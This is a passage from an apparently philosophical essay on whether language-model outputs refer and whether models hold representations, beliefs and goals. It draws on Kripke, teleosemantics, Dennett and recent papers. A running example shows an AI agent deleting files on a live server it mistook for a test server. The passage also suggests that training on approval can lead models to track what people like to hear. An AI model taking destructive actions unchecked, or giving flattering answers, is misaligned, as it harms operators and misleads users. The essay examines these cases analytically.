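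The Izzy case is a convincing argument that isolation does not prevent words from referring. But Izzy is a human being, and when he writes things like "Get me out of here!", we naturally assume he means something by it. A critic can accept the point about isolation and still say that a model, unlike Izzy, does not mean anything by what it writes.

### The aardvark and the bat

Kripke saw that a chain can break. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it to refer to the emperor. He concluded that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this intention can't be very demanding, since small children refer to things without having any thoughts about reference. They leave open whether models could have such an intention.

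Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models could not. Their argument has two premises:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain kinds of intentions.
2. Language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind.

It follows that the outputs mean nothing, however useful they are.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something caught in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they naturally assume she means that. Most people would still judge her statement false. Her intention therefore seems to determine what she said, even though the context favours another interpretation. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from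 a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the problem extends to unambiguous words, because any set of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages and something has to connect it to one of them. "Boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can also mean the storage space of a car in British English, and they think a speaker's intention settles which variety she is speaking. She need not think about this consciously. It is enough that her thought about the flying mammal led her to say "bat".

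Hattiangadi and Schoubye base the second premise on how models process text. A model receives tokens, which often don't correspond to units of meaning, and it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. Similar networks can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so they doubt that a model can register that its input is language at all. The model has also learned only to predict tokens. When Sita tells someone which train to take to New York University, she uses her beliefs about trains, whereas a model has only information about which tokens tend to occur together.

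Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain the impression of meaning as a useful pretence. Readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had produced it, and so give it "ersatz meaning". Someone who asks a chatbot to name a flying mammal and gets the answer "a bat" can learn something true this way, although strictly the word in the answer meant neither the animal nor the sports equipment.

Their support for the second premise is uneven. A model starts with the same numbers for every "bat", but it then adjusts them based on the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model, in which the adjusted numbers for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. This removes one reason for thinking that the model couldn't intend anything, though it doesn't show that it did. The step from "developers trained it to predict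 tokens" to "at most it intends to predict tokens" looks like the redescription fallacy.

The first premise is harder to assess. Sita's case shows that an intention can override the context when the two conflict, but it leaves open whether context can determine a meaning when there is no intention to override it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that context only helps listeners guess what a speaker meant, and that a model has no intended meaning to guess.

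### Replacing the intention

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, a paper from June 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's. Several philosophers who want to resist their conclusion grant that models may have no intentions, and look for something else that could give the models' words meaning.

According to Koch, Kripke required an intention to exclude people who take over a name and start using it for something else. Koch thinks that people usually use familiar names automatically, so a later use requires only that the speaker hasn't decided to depart from the established use. When someone first learns a name, though, something has to ensure that they will continue the existing practice. People ensure this by intending to use the name as others do, whoever its bearer may be. Koch argues that a model's design ensures it instead, because developers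 build models to use words as the training texts do, and a model can't decide to call an aardvark "Napoleon".

Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, doubts Koch's claim that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts do. Models learn from statistical patterns, which is probably not how people learn. A person can look at a beach ball and call it red, but a model without perception cannot. Green also thinks that, even for later uses of a word, lacking a contrary intention is not enough for reference. If a speaker said she had no intention of referring to anyone when she said "Barack Obama", we would start to doubt that she had referred to him.

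Green gives a simpler argument, based on what J. L. Austin called a phatic act, which is roughly uttering words with sensitivity to their grammar. If someone who knows no Swahili says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, his words still mean that the dog barks. There is good evidence that models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that the words they produce have their usual meanings too.

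In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies that he was describing what developers build models to do, not how the models do it. A person who can't issue warnings or apologies can still use names. Koch also argues that phatic acts do require intentions. Someone whose cough happens to sound like "go" hasn't uttered the word "go", because she didn't intend the sound as a word of English. And if Koch makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" at random, and somebody he has never heard of happens to have it, he hasn't referred to that person, even though he knows English grammar.

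Koch has the better argument about names, since grammar can't connect a name to one person rather than another. But his made-up name is also a problem for his own view. Models sometimes make up a plausible name for an author or a file. If something happens to have that name, the model's word doesn't refer to it, for the same reason that "Buguhajorishka" didn't. So whether a name in a model's output refers depends on how the model came to produce it, which a reader can't tell from the text.

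Shared names are a further complication. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training, with no intention required. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that the dominant source for "Muhammad" might be a famous boxer. A chatbot that told a bank customer named Muhammad his credit score would then be talking about the boxer. Green would treat the name as ambiguous and let the context decide, as it often does when people talk. This seems right for the bank customer, because his name presumably reached the chatbot through his own records, and that most recent link in the chain matters here rather than the model's training.

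In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication. He thinks the model's outputs can still be true or false because of what the programmers intended. *Does ChatGPT refer?*, a 2025 draft, uses Ruth Millikan's notion of a proper function, roughly what something is for. It takes the function of a language model to be producing true sentences relevant to particular queries.

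Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider a similar idea, that a maker's general intention can give a device's outputs their meaning. A precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about, and the reading is about that temperature because the maker intended the thermometer to show temperatures. But if one team builds a model as a chatbot and another builds the same model to measure how probable sentences are, they find it odd to say that only the chatbot produces meaningful text. Wheeler could perhaps accept that conclusion, since what counts as an error for Dennett's soft-drink machine also changes when its owners change its use.

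Pepp (2025) also separates reference from intention in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye group her with philosophers who compare models to copying devices. The abstract of her talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* explains how words could have meaning without intention. Words can get meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, or from the language they belong to. Human speech has meaning in both ways, and a model's output only in the second. If Pepp is right, Hattiangadi and Schoubye could be correct about everything models lack and still be wrong that the models' outputs are meaningless. They would presumably ask what makes the output English rather than some other possible language with the same words.

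### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald would answer that the output descends from English text. If a page about Shakespeare flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make it. They call this derivative reference. A model's sentences are usually new, but Lederman and Mahowald argue that its words can inherit their meanings from the training text. The sentences can be meaningful as wholes because whether the model writes intelligibly depends on whether its training text was intelligible, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

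Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if English had the same grammar but its words meant very different things, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. But a photocopier would also produce the same copies if the words meant something else, and they agree that photocopies are meaningful. Their stronger argument is that a copier preserves what the author wrote, whereas a model puts together something new.

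Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a harder problem for the comparison, which they call the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and state some facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him.

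Their other example is a model that makes a picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and describes the picture using those names. They say models should be able to do this, but don't report a run. Suppose the model draws a boat and calls the sail "Orla". The name can't have got its reference from the training text, because that sail didn't exist until the model drew it.

Perhaps some human intention supplies the reference at another point. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate a model's responses during training, but they expect that models without such training could also do the task well enough. They consider the user who asks for the picture, but a random process could have generated the same request by chance. They think the reader is the most promising candidate. However, a frog could evolve to make a croak that sounds like "rain" only on nights before it rains.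 The croak wouldn't be the English word, even though a listener could learn about the weather from it.

They note that the problem would disappear if models had their own beliefs and intentions, as they may on theories that attribute such states whenever this explains behaviour well. Koch's account suggests a less demanding solution. He thinks a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description in words whose reference it had inherited. "Orla" could then refer to the sail because the model described Orla as the triangle above the hull. But a description gives a name its reference only if somebody stipulates that the name refers to whatever fits the description, and stipulating that seems to involve another intention.

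### Having the object in mind

Pepp's proposal about basic reference, which Millière and Buckner report, might supply the missing capacity to have a particular object in mind. The picture is a good candidate for such an object, because everything a model writes returns to it as input. The sail is part of what the model is processing, whereas Peano is connected to the model only through other people's words. If the model has the sail in mind, that would explain how "Orla" comes to refer to the sail.

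The example doesn't show that models have this capacity. A short conventional program could draw a boat, pick a label for the sail from a list, and print sentences containing the label, but few people would say it was thinking of the sail. The capacity might also extend only to the text. When an agent on the wrong server processes a list of files, someone who accepts Pepp's suggestion still has to decide whether the agent has the server in mind by doing so, as we have a person in mind by seeing their face, or has only the list in mind.

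Without some such capacity, the causal theory supports only the conclusion that a model's words refer, which doesn't show that the model itself refers to anything. Philosophers distinguish what a speaker's words refer to from what the speaker refers to. In Green's example, his neighbour admires a wolfhound and calls it a deerhound. Her word refers to deerhounds, but she is referring to the wolfhound. With a photocopier or a printed manual, only the words refer. A copied page can refer to the test server although nothing in the photocopier is directed at any server. Koch has some sympathy for the view that a model itself refers to whatever its words refer to, but his argument, like Mandelkern and Linzen's, is only about the words.

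In the server example, the relevant chain probably runs through the engineer's message and not the training text. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and use it with the same reference for the rest of the conversation. The company's staff called one machine "the test server", the engineer typed the phrase, and the agent repeated it in its plan, where it still referred to that machine. The address in the settings file referred to the live server, because somebody had assigned it to that server. Both expressions referred successfully, and the disaster happened because they referred to different machines.

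The causal theory doesn't require the agent to be able to detect this. Luke can't discover by thinking about the name "Peano" that it leads back to someone other than the man who proved incompleteness, and an agent can't work out from the phrase "test server" which machine the phrase refers to. On this theory, the plan can be true or false of a particular machine, but reference requires so little knowledge that it is poor evidence that the plan is correct. Even someone who agrees with Hattiangadi and Schoubye, and only pretends that the plan means something, would check the address before approving the deletion. Before skipping that check, an operator would need evidence that something in the agent responds to which machine it has actually reached, and the history of its words can't provide that evidence.

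## The case that training can give internal states the job of representing the world

An operator has to look inside an agent to learn whether it responds to the machine it has actually reached. Many philosophers also look inside a system to explain aboutness. They try to explain how an inner state can be about something in terms of causes, effects and history, without assuming that anything has meaning to begin with. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of this kind have converged on two conditions. The information condition requires a state to carry reliable information about the thing it represents, as smoke does about fire. The use condition requires the system to use that information, so that altering the state would alter the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense.

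Information alone is too common to amount to representation, since every effect carries information about its cause. The dust on a server's fan carries information about how long ago somebody last cleaned it, but nothing in the server uses the dust. Certain cells in the visual cortex are better candidates for representations, because they fire when there is an edge in front of the animal and later stages of vision use their firing to find things such as food.

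### The frog's mistake

A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, flying things. Flies usually cause the brain state that triggers the snap, but sometimes a bee does. It seems natural to say that the frog has then mistaken the bee for a fly. But if a state is about whatever causes it, this one is about flies, bees, or anything else that sets it off, such as a thrown pellet, and the frog is right every time. The use condition doesn't help, because the frog snaps either way. A theory built only on these two conditions therefore can't explain how a state could be wrong, and a state that can't be wrong about anything doesn't seem to represent anything.

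The usual remedy is to ask what the state is for. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the dominant theory of biological function, on which a part's function is what earlier parts of its kind did that explains why such parts still exist. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but past hearts helped animals survive by pumping, so pumping is the heart's function and the noise is a side effect. Teleosemantic theories apply this idea to representation, holding that a state's content depends on the function that selection or learning gave it. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed such theories in the 1980s, and Nicholas Shea published another in 2018.

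Suppose that flies fed the frog's ancestors and bees mostly stung them. Frogs now have the state because it responded to flies, so its function is to respond to flies. When a bee triggers it, the state fails to perform that function, as a heart does when it stops pumping, and so the frog misrepresents the bee.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, lists three processes that can supply functions of this sort on Shea's account: natural selection, a contribution to the survival of one individual, and learning from feedback. Training a neural network looks like learning from feedback. Each round of training strengthens whatever inside the network improved its score, so we can find out what a state is for by asking how it raised the score.

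### What predicting text selects for

The vector grounding problem is Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of Harnad's dictionary problem. A language model does only arithmetic on its internal vectors, which are lists of numbers, so it is unclear how the vectors could be about anything without a reader to interpret them.

On the information condition, they argue that a language model gets information about the world much as most people get information about enriched uranium, through others. The people who wrote the training text had seen and measured the things they wrote about, so patterns in the text carry information about those things. Williams objects that people often write about things that are absent, long past or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That seems right about single occurrences of a word, but a library of history books still carries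 plenty of information about battles that ended long ago.

The harder problem is to show that training can give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Millière and Buckner credit the philosopher Patrick Butlin with the 2021 objection that next-token prediction doesn't look like a task that could do this. The first stage of training rewards a correct prediction whether or not the text is true.

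Williams gives an example in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news has hardly spread, and most people still write that the capital is Warsaw. A model that completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" has said something false about Poland but predicted the text correctly. Training on prediction alone would count this as a success, so the state behind the answer seems to have the job of tracking what people write about Poland's capital.

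Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a system can have one function as a means to another. A language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, but some of its states may help it do so by keeping track of what the text describes. Because each situation can be described in many ways, memorising every description would take an enormous amount of storage, whereas a model that worked out the situation could predict many descriptions from it. Training should therefore favour states that track the situation, at least where the text follows it closely. Their main example is a network trained on records of Othello games, which appears to have formed states that track the board. They are tentative about this argument and expect it to apply in limited domains, because ordinary writing doesn't follow fixed rules as a game does.

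The efficiency argument makes it plausible that tracking the world is often a good way of predicting text. It doesn't remove Butlin's worry, because in cases like Kraków, where the best prediction differs from the truth, this stage of training still rewards the prediction. Williams allows that a model might or might not track the world in such cases. If asked to write like someone who is bad at geography, it could start from the real capital and change it to a wrong one, or it could rely on patterns among the words throughout.

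### Training against the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière place more importance on the later stages of training. They imagine developers who show judges pairs of answers from a model and ask them to rank the answers only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. A judge who had heard about Kraków would mark "Warsaw" as wrong, however many people still wrote it. Direct preference optimisation then adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-ranked answers more probable. Internal states survive this process because they helped the model get the facts right, so they acquire the function of carrying information about the facts.

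A model can have such states even if it sometimes makes things up, since a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Cells that respond to edges represent edges without knowing anything about them, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model's states could likewise represent the world without any understanding.

Another philosopher, Grindrod, finds it odd that a fairly marginal procedure should determine whether a model has intentionality, when most of its impressive abilities come from the earlier stage of training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having such abilities is separate from having states that are about things. Many simple animals have such states, and a very capable system might have none. This is a good answer for anyone who accepts that content depends on function.

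But the same theory also implies, more strangely, that two networks with identical weights can differ in whether their states represent anything. Suppose an untrained network's random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a fully trained model. It would respond to every question exactly as the trained model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states would nevertheless be about nothing, because nothing selected them, although even a brief period of further training would begin to change this. Such coincidences don't happen in practice, but the example implies that an inspector with complete access to a model's weights couldn't work out what its states represent without also knowing how developers had trained it.

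### Why a camera or a body is not enough

People use the word "grounding" for several different things, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations that come from perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work that speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
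- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, such as a database.

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding explains how representations come to be about the world, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. The paper makes an exception for words like "and", for which conceptual role may be enough. Harnad proposed sensorimotor grounding, but inside a network a picture of a dog is also a list of numbers, so linking the word "dog" to it doesn't explain how either comes to be about dogs.

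This is why Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A model that handles only text could acquire the right functions from judges who rate its accuracy, so senses aren't necessary. To show that senses aren't sufficient, they cite CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with their captions. Its training scored only the matching, and they doubt that this gave its states any function of tracking the world. For bodies, they cite SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction down into steps for a robot to carry out. The developers didn't train the language model any further on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot gave its states no new function. The developers of a later system, RT-2, did train the model itself to turn camera images and instructions into movements that achieve physical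 goals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think the body probably does contribute in that case.

The verdict on CLIP seems too harsh. If training to predict Othello moves can favour states that track the board because tracking it is efficient, then training to match photographs with captions should favour states that track dogs for the same reason. Dogs also cause photographs of dogs more directly than they cause sentences about dogs. The point about SayCan is more convincing, and it also applies to software agents. An agent's tools put it in contact with a server, but on this theory that contact gives its states a new function only if what happened to servers affected its training.

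### When the structure matches

Some philosophers think a representation can work like a map, by having the same structure as what it represents. The standard example is a group of cells in the rat brain, each of which becomes active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to have strong connections, so the pattern of connections mirrors the layout of the rat's surroundings. Some researchers have proposed that rats plan routes by activating this network while standing still.

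A structural correspondence pairs internal states with external things so that, whenever two states stand in some internal relation, the things they are paired with stand in a matching external relation. The two relations can be of different kinds, so closeness between vectors might match similarity between colours.

Matches like this are easy to find. Suppose four states in a network have the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. Their order matches the heights of any four mountains of different heights, the ages of four engineers, and the dates of four battles. If a match were enough for representation, the states would represent all of these.

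Williams, drawing on Shea, therefore requires the system to exploit the match, which involves two conditions. First, the system's processing must respond to the internal relation. The neurons in a person's brain probably differ slightly in colour, and one could pair their shades with something in her surroundings, but nothing in the brain reacts to those shades. Second, the system's success must depend on how good the match is. Distances between states in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances between its states, how well it caught flies would not depend on how closely they matched the asteroids.

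For a language model, the serious alternative is that its internal states represent patterns in text rather than the world. People use the words "violet" and "purple" in similar contexts, so the statistics of colour words mirror the colours to some extent. States that match the statistics will also match the colours, but perhaps only as a by-product. Finding a match with the colours therefore doesn't show whether the model uses that match or the one with the statistics.

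Williams proposes a way to test whether a model's internal states represent the world or only the statistics of words. The two differ in the case of capitals, because writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's internal states to fit the facts more closely, then to fit the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on performance. They would first have to decide what counts as good performance. Williams thinks it means giving probable answers for a model trained only to predict text, and includes giving true answers for a model later trained on human ratings. The structural approach therefore still depends on training history to define success. Williams concludes that text-only models might represent the real world, and that nobody has yet done the experiments that would settle the question.

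### Truth, text or approval

In practice, judges compare an answer with what they believe or can look up, not directly with the world, and they also respond to how helpful and polite it seems. In a common version of the method, developers then train a second network to predict the judges' ratings, and the language model learns to score well with that network. A true answer that most judges believe to be false would usually lose. If the judges know nothing about a subject, a confident and well-organised answer could easily beat a correct one. Coelho Mollo and Millière's imaginary judges rank answers by truth alone, so they avoid this difficulty. As Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise, the argument covers real training only where accuracy was among the things developers rewarded.

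A defender can point out that natural selection rewards frogs for surviving and reproducing, not for detecting flies. Yet few people would say that the brain state that makes a frog snap at a fly is about reproduction. We say it is about flies because catching flies explains how the frog's ancestors survived. Training might likewise reward approval without making a model's states about approval. When judges can recognise a true answer, its truth explains why they approved of it, and the states that produced it have the function of tracking the facts.

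This defence is convincing for subjects that the judges know well. On other subjects, something else explains their approval, perhaps that the answer agreed with popular opinion. By the same reasoning, the states behind those answers would have the job of tracking popular opinion. A single model could have some states that are about the world and others that are about what people like to hear, and a user could not tell from its fluent answers which kind had produced them.

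Text causes a further problem. As long as writers, judges and the facts all agree that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, training rewards a state equally for tracking any of the three. The history of selection then doesn't settle what the state is about. The possible answers differ only when something changes, as in the example of Kraków:

| What the state has the job of tracking | Is "Warsaw" an error after the move? |
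|---|---|
| The capital of Poland | Yes, immediately |
| What people write about the capital | Only once most writers have caught up |
| What the judges would approve | Only once the judges have heard the news |

The frog example has the same weakness. Williams describes the frog's target as flies "or nutritious objects", and natural selection may not distinguish between the two. In a note, Coelho Mollo and Millière call such worries misguided, arguing that theories of content are scientific theories meant to explain behaviour. That is reasonable for frogs, since a biologist can usually predict the same snap under either description, but less so for language models. People rely on them for subjects where popular belief is wrong or the facts have recently changed, and in those cases whether the model has made a mistake depends on which description is used.

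Developers can narrow the possibilities by training on cases where the three differ, for example by giving judges good evidence against a common misconception. Every such case counts against the view that the states track popular opinion, though some possibilities will always remain. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might assign functions in some artificial systems. But if the states were about the facts because developers wanted them to be, their aboutness would come from people's purposes, as a road map's does. The theory was supposed to explain how the states could be about the world without relying on those purposes.

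### Profiles and fictions

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks this debate starts from too simple a picture of reference, in which one word hooks onto one thing. People can't inspect each other's minds for such hooks, so they judge that somebody is referring to Paris because she can tell it apart from Paris, Texas, connect it with the Louvre, and accept correction if she calls it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities a referential profile. People's dealings with Paris have left traces of the profile in writing, and training turns those traces into numerical relations inside a model, which the context can then activate. On this account, a language model is connected to the world through relations among words, so relational and referential grounding are not independent. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference but no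 human understanding.

Profiles are a more realistic description of what a model would need to talk sensibly about Paris, but they don't settle whether its states track the city or the writing about it. A state that tracked only text could also keep the two Parises apart, because people write about them differently. And a model's profile for Poland would keep including Warsaw until the model received text about the move.

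Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives a rival answer. It treats a language model as a model in the scientist's sense, like a city map or the equations for a pendulum. What such a model represents depends on norms for how it should be used. Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and that its makers decide what is appropriate when they filter the training data and fine-tune the model. If someone types "Venus is a" and the model continues with "planet", the output stands for the English word, not a kind of astronomical body. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a fiction that the user imagines with the model's help, and tracking the truth is not one of the model's functions.

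Ruyant gives three reasons to doubt that language models represent the world, and admits that they are debatable. Tokens often don't correspond to meaningful units (some models split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired"), so they can't stand for things in the world. Developers train the models on texts, not on measurements of the world, and they call them models of language. None of these reasons is very strong. The letters of "Venus" don't stand for parts of the planet, yet the word still refers to it, and what developers call a model is weak evidence about what goes on inside it.

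The second reason overlooks the later training, and Ruyant may concede more than intended by including factual constraints among the standards that determine which texts are appropriate. If the makers count a false answer as inappropriate, which texts are appropriate depends partly on how the world is. A model that accurately represented the class of appropriate texts would have to get many facts right. Ruyant would still disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about what the model's states are about, but they would agree about many of the cases in which it had gone wrong.

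### What the agent's state was for

If teleosemantics is right, the agent on the wrong server may have made a mistake of its own, which Searle would deny. Suppose developers trained the agent on many tasks on different machines and rewarded it only when the right files on the right machine had changed. This could have favoured an internal state whose job was to track which machine the agent was connected to. The company's servers need not have appeared in the training, just as the frog's ancestors never met the particular fly in front of it. When the agent connected to the live server, the state would have been about that server because it was the machine at the other end of the connection. If the state classified the live server as the test server, it misrepresented the live server, and that error made the plan go wrong.

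Suppose instead that training rewarded the agent for following the wording of instructions and for writing reports that judges liked. The agent's "test server" state might then have had the job of recording what the engineer asked for, and it would have done so correctly. No state would have been wrong about the live server, because none had the job of tracking which server the agent was connected to. The agent could have produced an identical plan in either case. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer would need to know whether training included tasks in which the instructions named one machine and the tools reached another, and whether the agent lost reward for failing to notice.

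On Ruyant's account, the plan was an example of an appropriate plan for a test server. Ruyant compares taking a language model's output as a direct description of the world to using a map of Lisbon to find one's way around Brussels. The map may be accurate, and the traveller gets lost because she has misused it. Likewise, whoever let the plan run on the live server without checking the address would have misused a sound plan.

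Even if developers could prove that a state has the job of tracking the connection, they wouldn't know how often it gets the connection right. An animal may do best to flee from many harmless shadows, because missing one real predator could kill it. Its predator-detecting state is then wrong most of the time but is still about predators. An operator would also need to measure how often the agent notices when the address and the instruction don't match.

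## The case that a system thinks if that best explains what it does

An engineer who uses somebody else's agent usually can't find out what functions training gave its internal states, but she can watch how it behaves. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and aims if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, whatever its history or materials. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are its best-known defenders.

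### Three ways to predict a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three approaches, called stances, that someone playing chess against a computer might use to predict its next move.

From the physical stance, the player would trace the electricity through the circuits until the machine printed a move. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the player would ignore the circuits and follow the program, assuming that every part did its job. But the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, the player supposes that the computer aims to win and has information about where the pieces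 are, and works out the most rational move. She expects it to take her queen if it can do so without losing anything in return.

A prediction from the intentional stance can fail even when nothing is broken, because a weakness in the program may make it miss the best move. Dennett observes that when such a prediction about a person fails, we first suppose that they lacked some information or wanted something else, and only later doubt their rationality. This is sensible, but it lets an interpreter explain away almost any surprise. Successful predictions are therefore much better evidence for an attribution than explanations made afterwards.

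### Nothing further to find

In 1971, Dennett thought it was misplaced to ask whether a chess computer really had beliefs, since a player would predict the same move whether she spoke of the computer's beliefs or of its "information-store". Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, makes the stronger claim that any system is a believer in the fullest sense if the intentional stance reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

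On Dennett's view, if attributing beliefs to a system best explains what it does, there is no deeper, original intentionality that it might still lack. For him, the relevant difference between the traveller and her road map is that attributing beliefs to the map doesn't help us predict anything, while we can predict where the traveller will walk by supposing that she believes there is a bridge ahead and wants to cross the river.

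Dennett denies that this makes belief a matter of opinion. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he compares a Martian who charts people's physical paths with an Earthling who predicts what they will do from their beliefs and desires. If a friend promises to bring wine to dinner, we can predict that a bottle will arrive whichever shop she visits and however she travels. Someone who knew only the physics would be astonished when the prediction came true. The pattern is real, but we can see it only by considering what people believe and want. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a similar point about an AI agent that held many conversations over a day as a party took shape. Unless we attribute a goal to the agent, little connects the conversations or explains the party.

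Jerry Fodor agreed that we predict people well by attributing beliefs to them, but he thought this worked because beliefs are distinct structures in the brain. On his view, a system could behave exactly as if it had beliefs without having any. Dennett denies that this is possible, which is probably the main reason people reject his view.

Davidson's version gives more weight to language. Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter starts with only a person's behaviour and has to work out her beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her words together. David Lewis proposed a similar exercise but let the interpreter use every physical fact about the person. A chess computer has no words to interpret, so it fits Dennett's version better than Davidson's.

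Both philosophers think an interpreter has to treat most of a system's beliefs as true. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mainly of true beliefs. For instance, someone who wrongly believes there is a snake on a bar stool may correctly believe that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake.

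### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, begin with an ordinary observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers that the capital is Paris. They mean this literally, and they add several principles that connect answering with other mental states:

- Anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it.
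- Anything that knows things also believes them.
- Answering is an action, and anything that acts has intentions.
- Anything with intentions has the goal of carrying them out.

They conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals, and is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

Cappelen and Dever treat a system's behaviour as evidence that it has beliefs, whereas Dennett holds that having beliefs consists in behaving in a certain way. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we reasonably suspect him even though he could be innocent. Similarly, they argue, the Chinese room and the octopus show only that good answers could come from something that understands nothing. A critic would have to identify something that people have and models lack, and show that it is necessary for understanding.

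The weak point is the opening observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people detect minds with a success rate well over 99%. We hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for something with beliefs, for example. They admit that ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, may have fooled some people, but only briefly. However, nearly all our successes involved people, animals and household objects, and among these, fluent conversation was a reliable sign of a mind. A shopkeeper who has spotted every bad forgery for thirty years might still accept the first good one. Freire and colleagues' warning about linguistic pareidolia applies here, because nobody has checked our judgement on cases like language models.

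Cappelen and Dever also answer the charge that a model's intentionality is only derived, which they take to mean that its content originates outside the model. Suppose Alex thinks to herself, "Quarks come in three colours." She could not have had this thought without learning the words, whose meanings other people had already established. Even the beliefs she forms by sight have their content partly because evolution shaped her visual system. If getting content from outside doesn't stop Alex from having beliefs, it doesn't stop a model from having them either.

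This is a good reply to objections about where a model's content comes from. But a road map also needs people to keep reading it as a map, whereas Alex's thought about quarks needs no reader. Cappelen and Dever's example doesn't show that a model's states can do without a reader too. An agent supports their view better than a chatbot does, because its plan can guide its next twenty commands without anyone reading it.

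### Stable enough to want something

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether language models meet the conditions that existing theories set for having a mind. They find good evidence that models have inner representations, including states that carry information about the world and influence the model's output. They are much less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require.

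A system might represent which files are old without wanting to do anything about them. For an interpretationist, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. An agent that wanted to free disk space should therefore try another method if the first one failed, and stop once it had enough space. If it didn't behave this way, saying that it wanted to free disk space would explain very little.

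Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from experiments in which Mei and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play games, including the Ultimatum Game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3 tended to offer more as the proposer if it had previously played the responder. The GPT-4 version's offers did not change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can use game theory when dealing with other agents.

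The results fit the idea that playing one role taught the models something about the other. They also fit the simpler explanation that the earlier round was still in the conversation and influenced the next number. Goldstein and Levinstein call the behaviour suggestive and recommend testing whether a model's strategies stay the same under different prompts.

Coding agents provide stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, write code across several files, run tests and change their plans when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein have three reservations: the agents get their goals from users, they start each session without memories, and several stages of training and instruction influence their behaviour without a clear overall goal. The first two don't weaken the evidence much. An employee also gets many goals from her manager, and someone with severe amnesia can still want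 lunch. The third matters more, because a collection of separate tendencies might look like a single goal until two of them conflicted.

### Goals without a decision about minds

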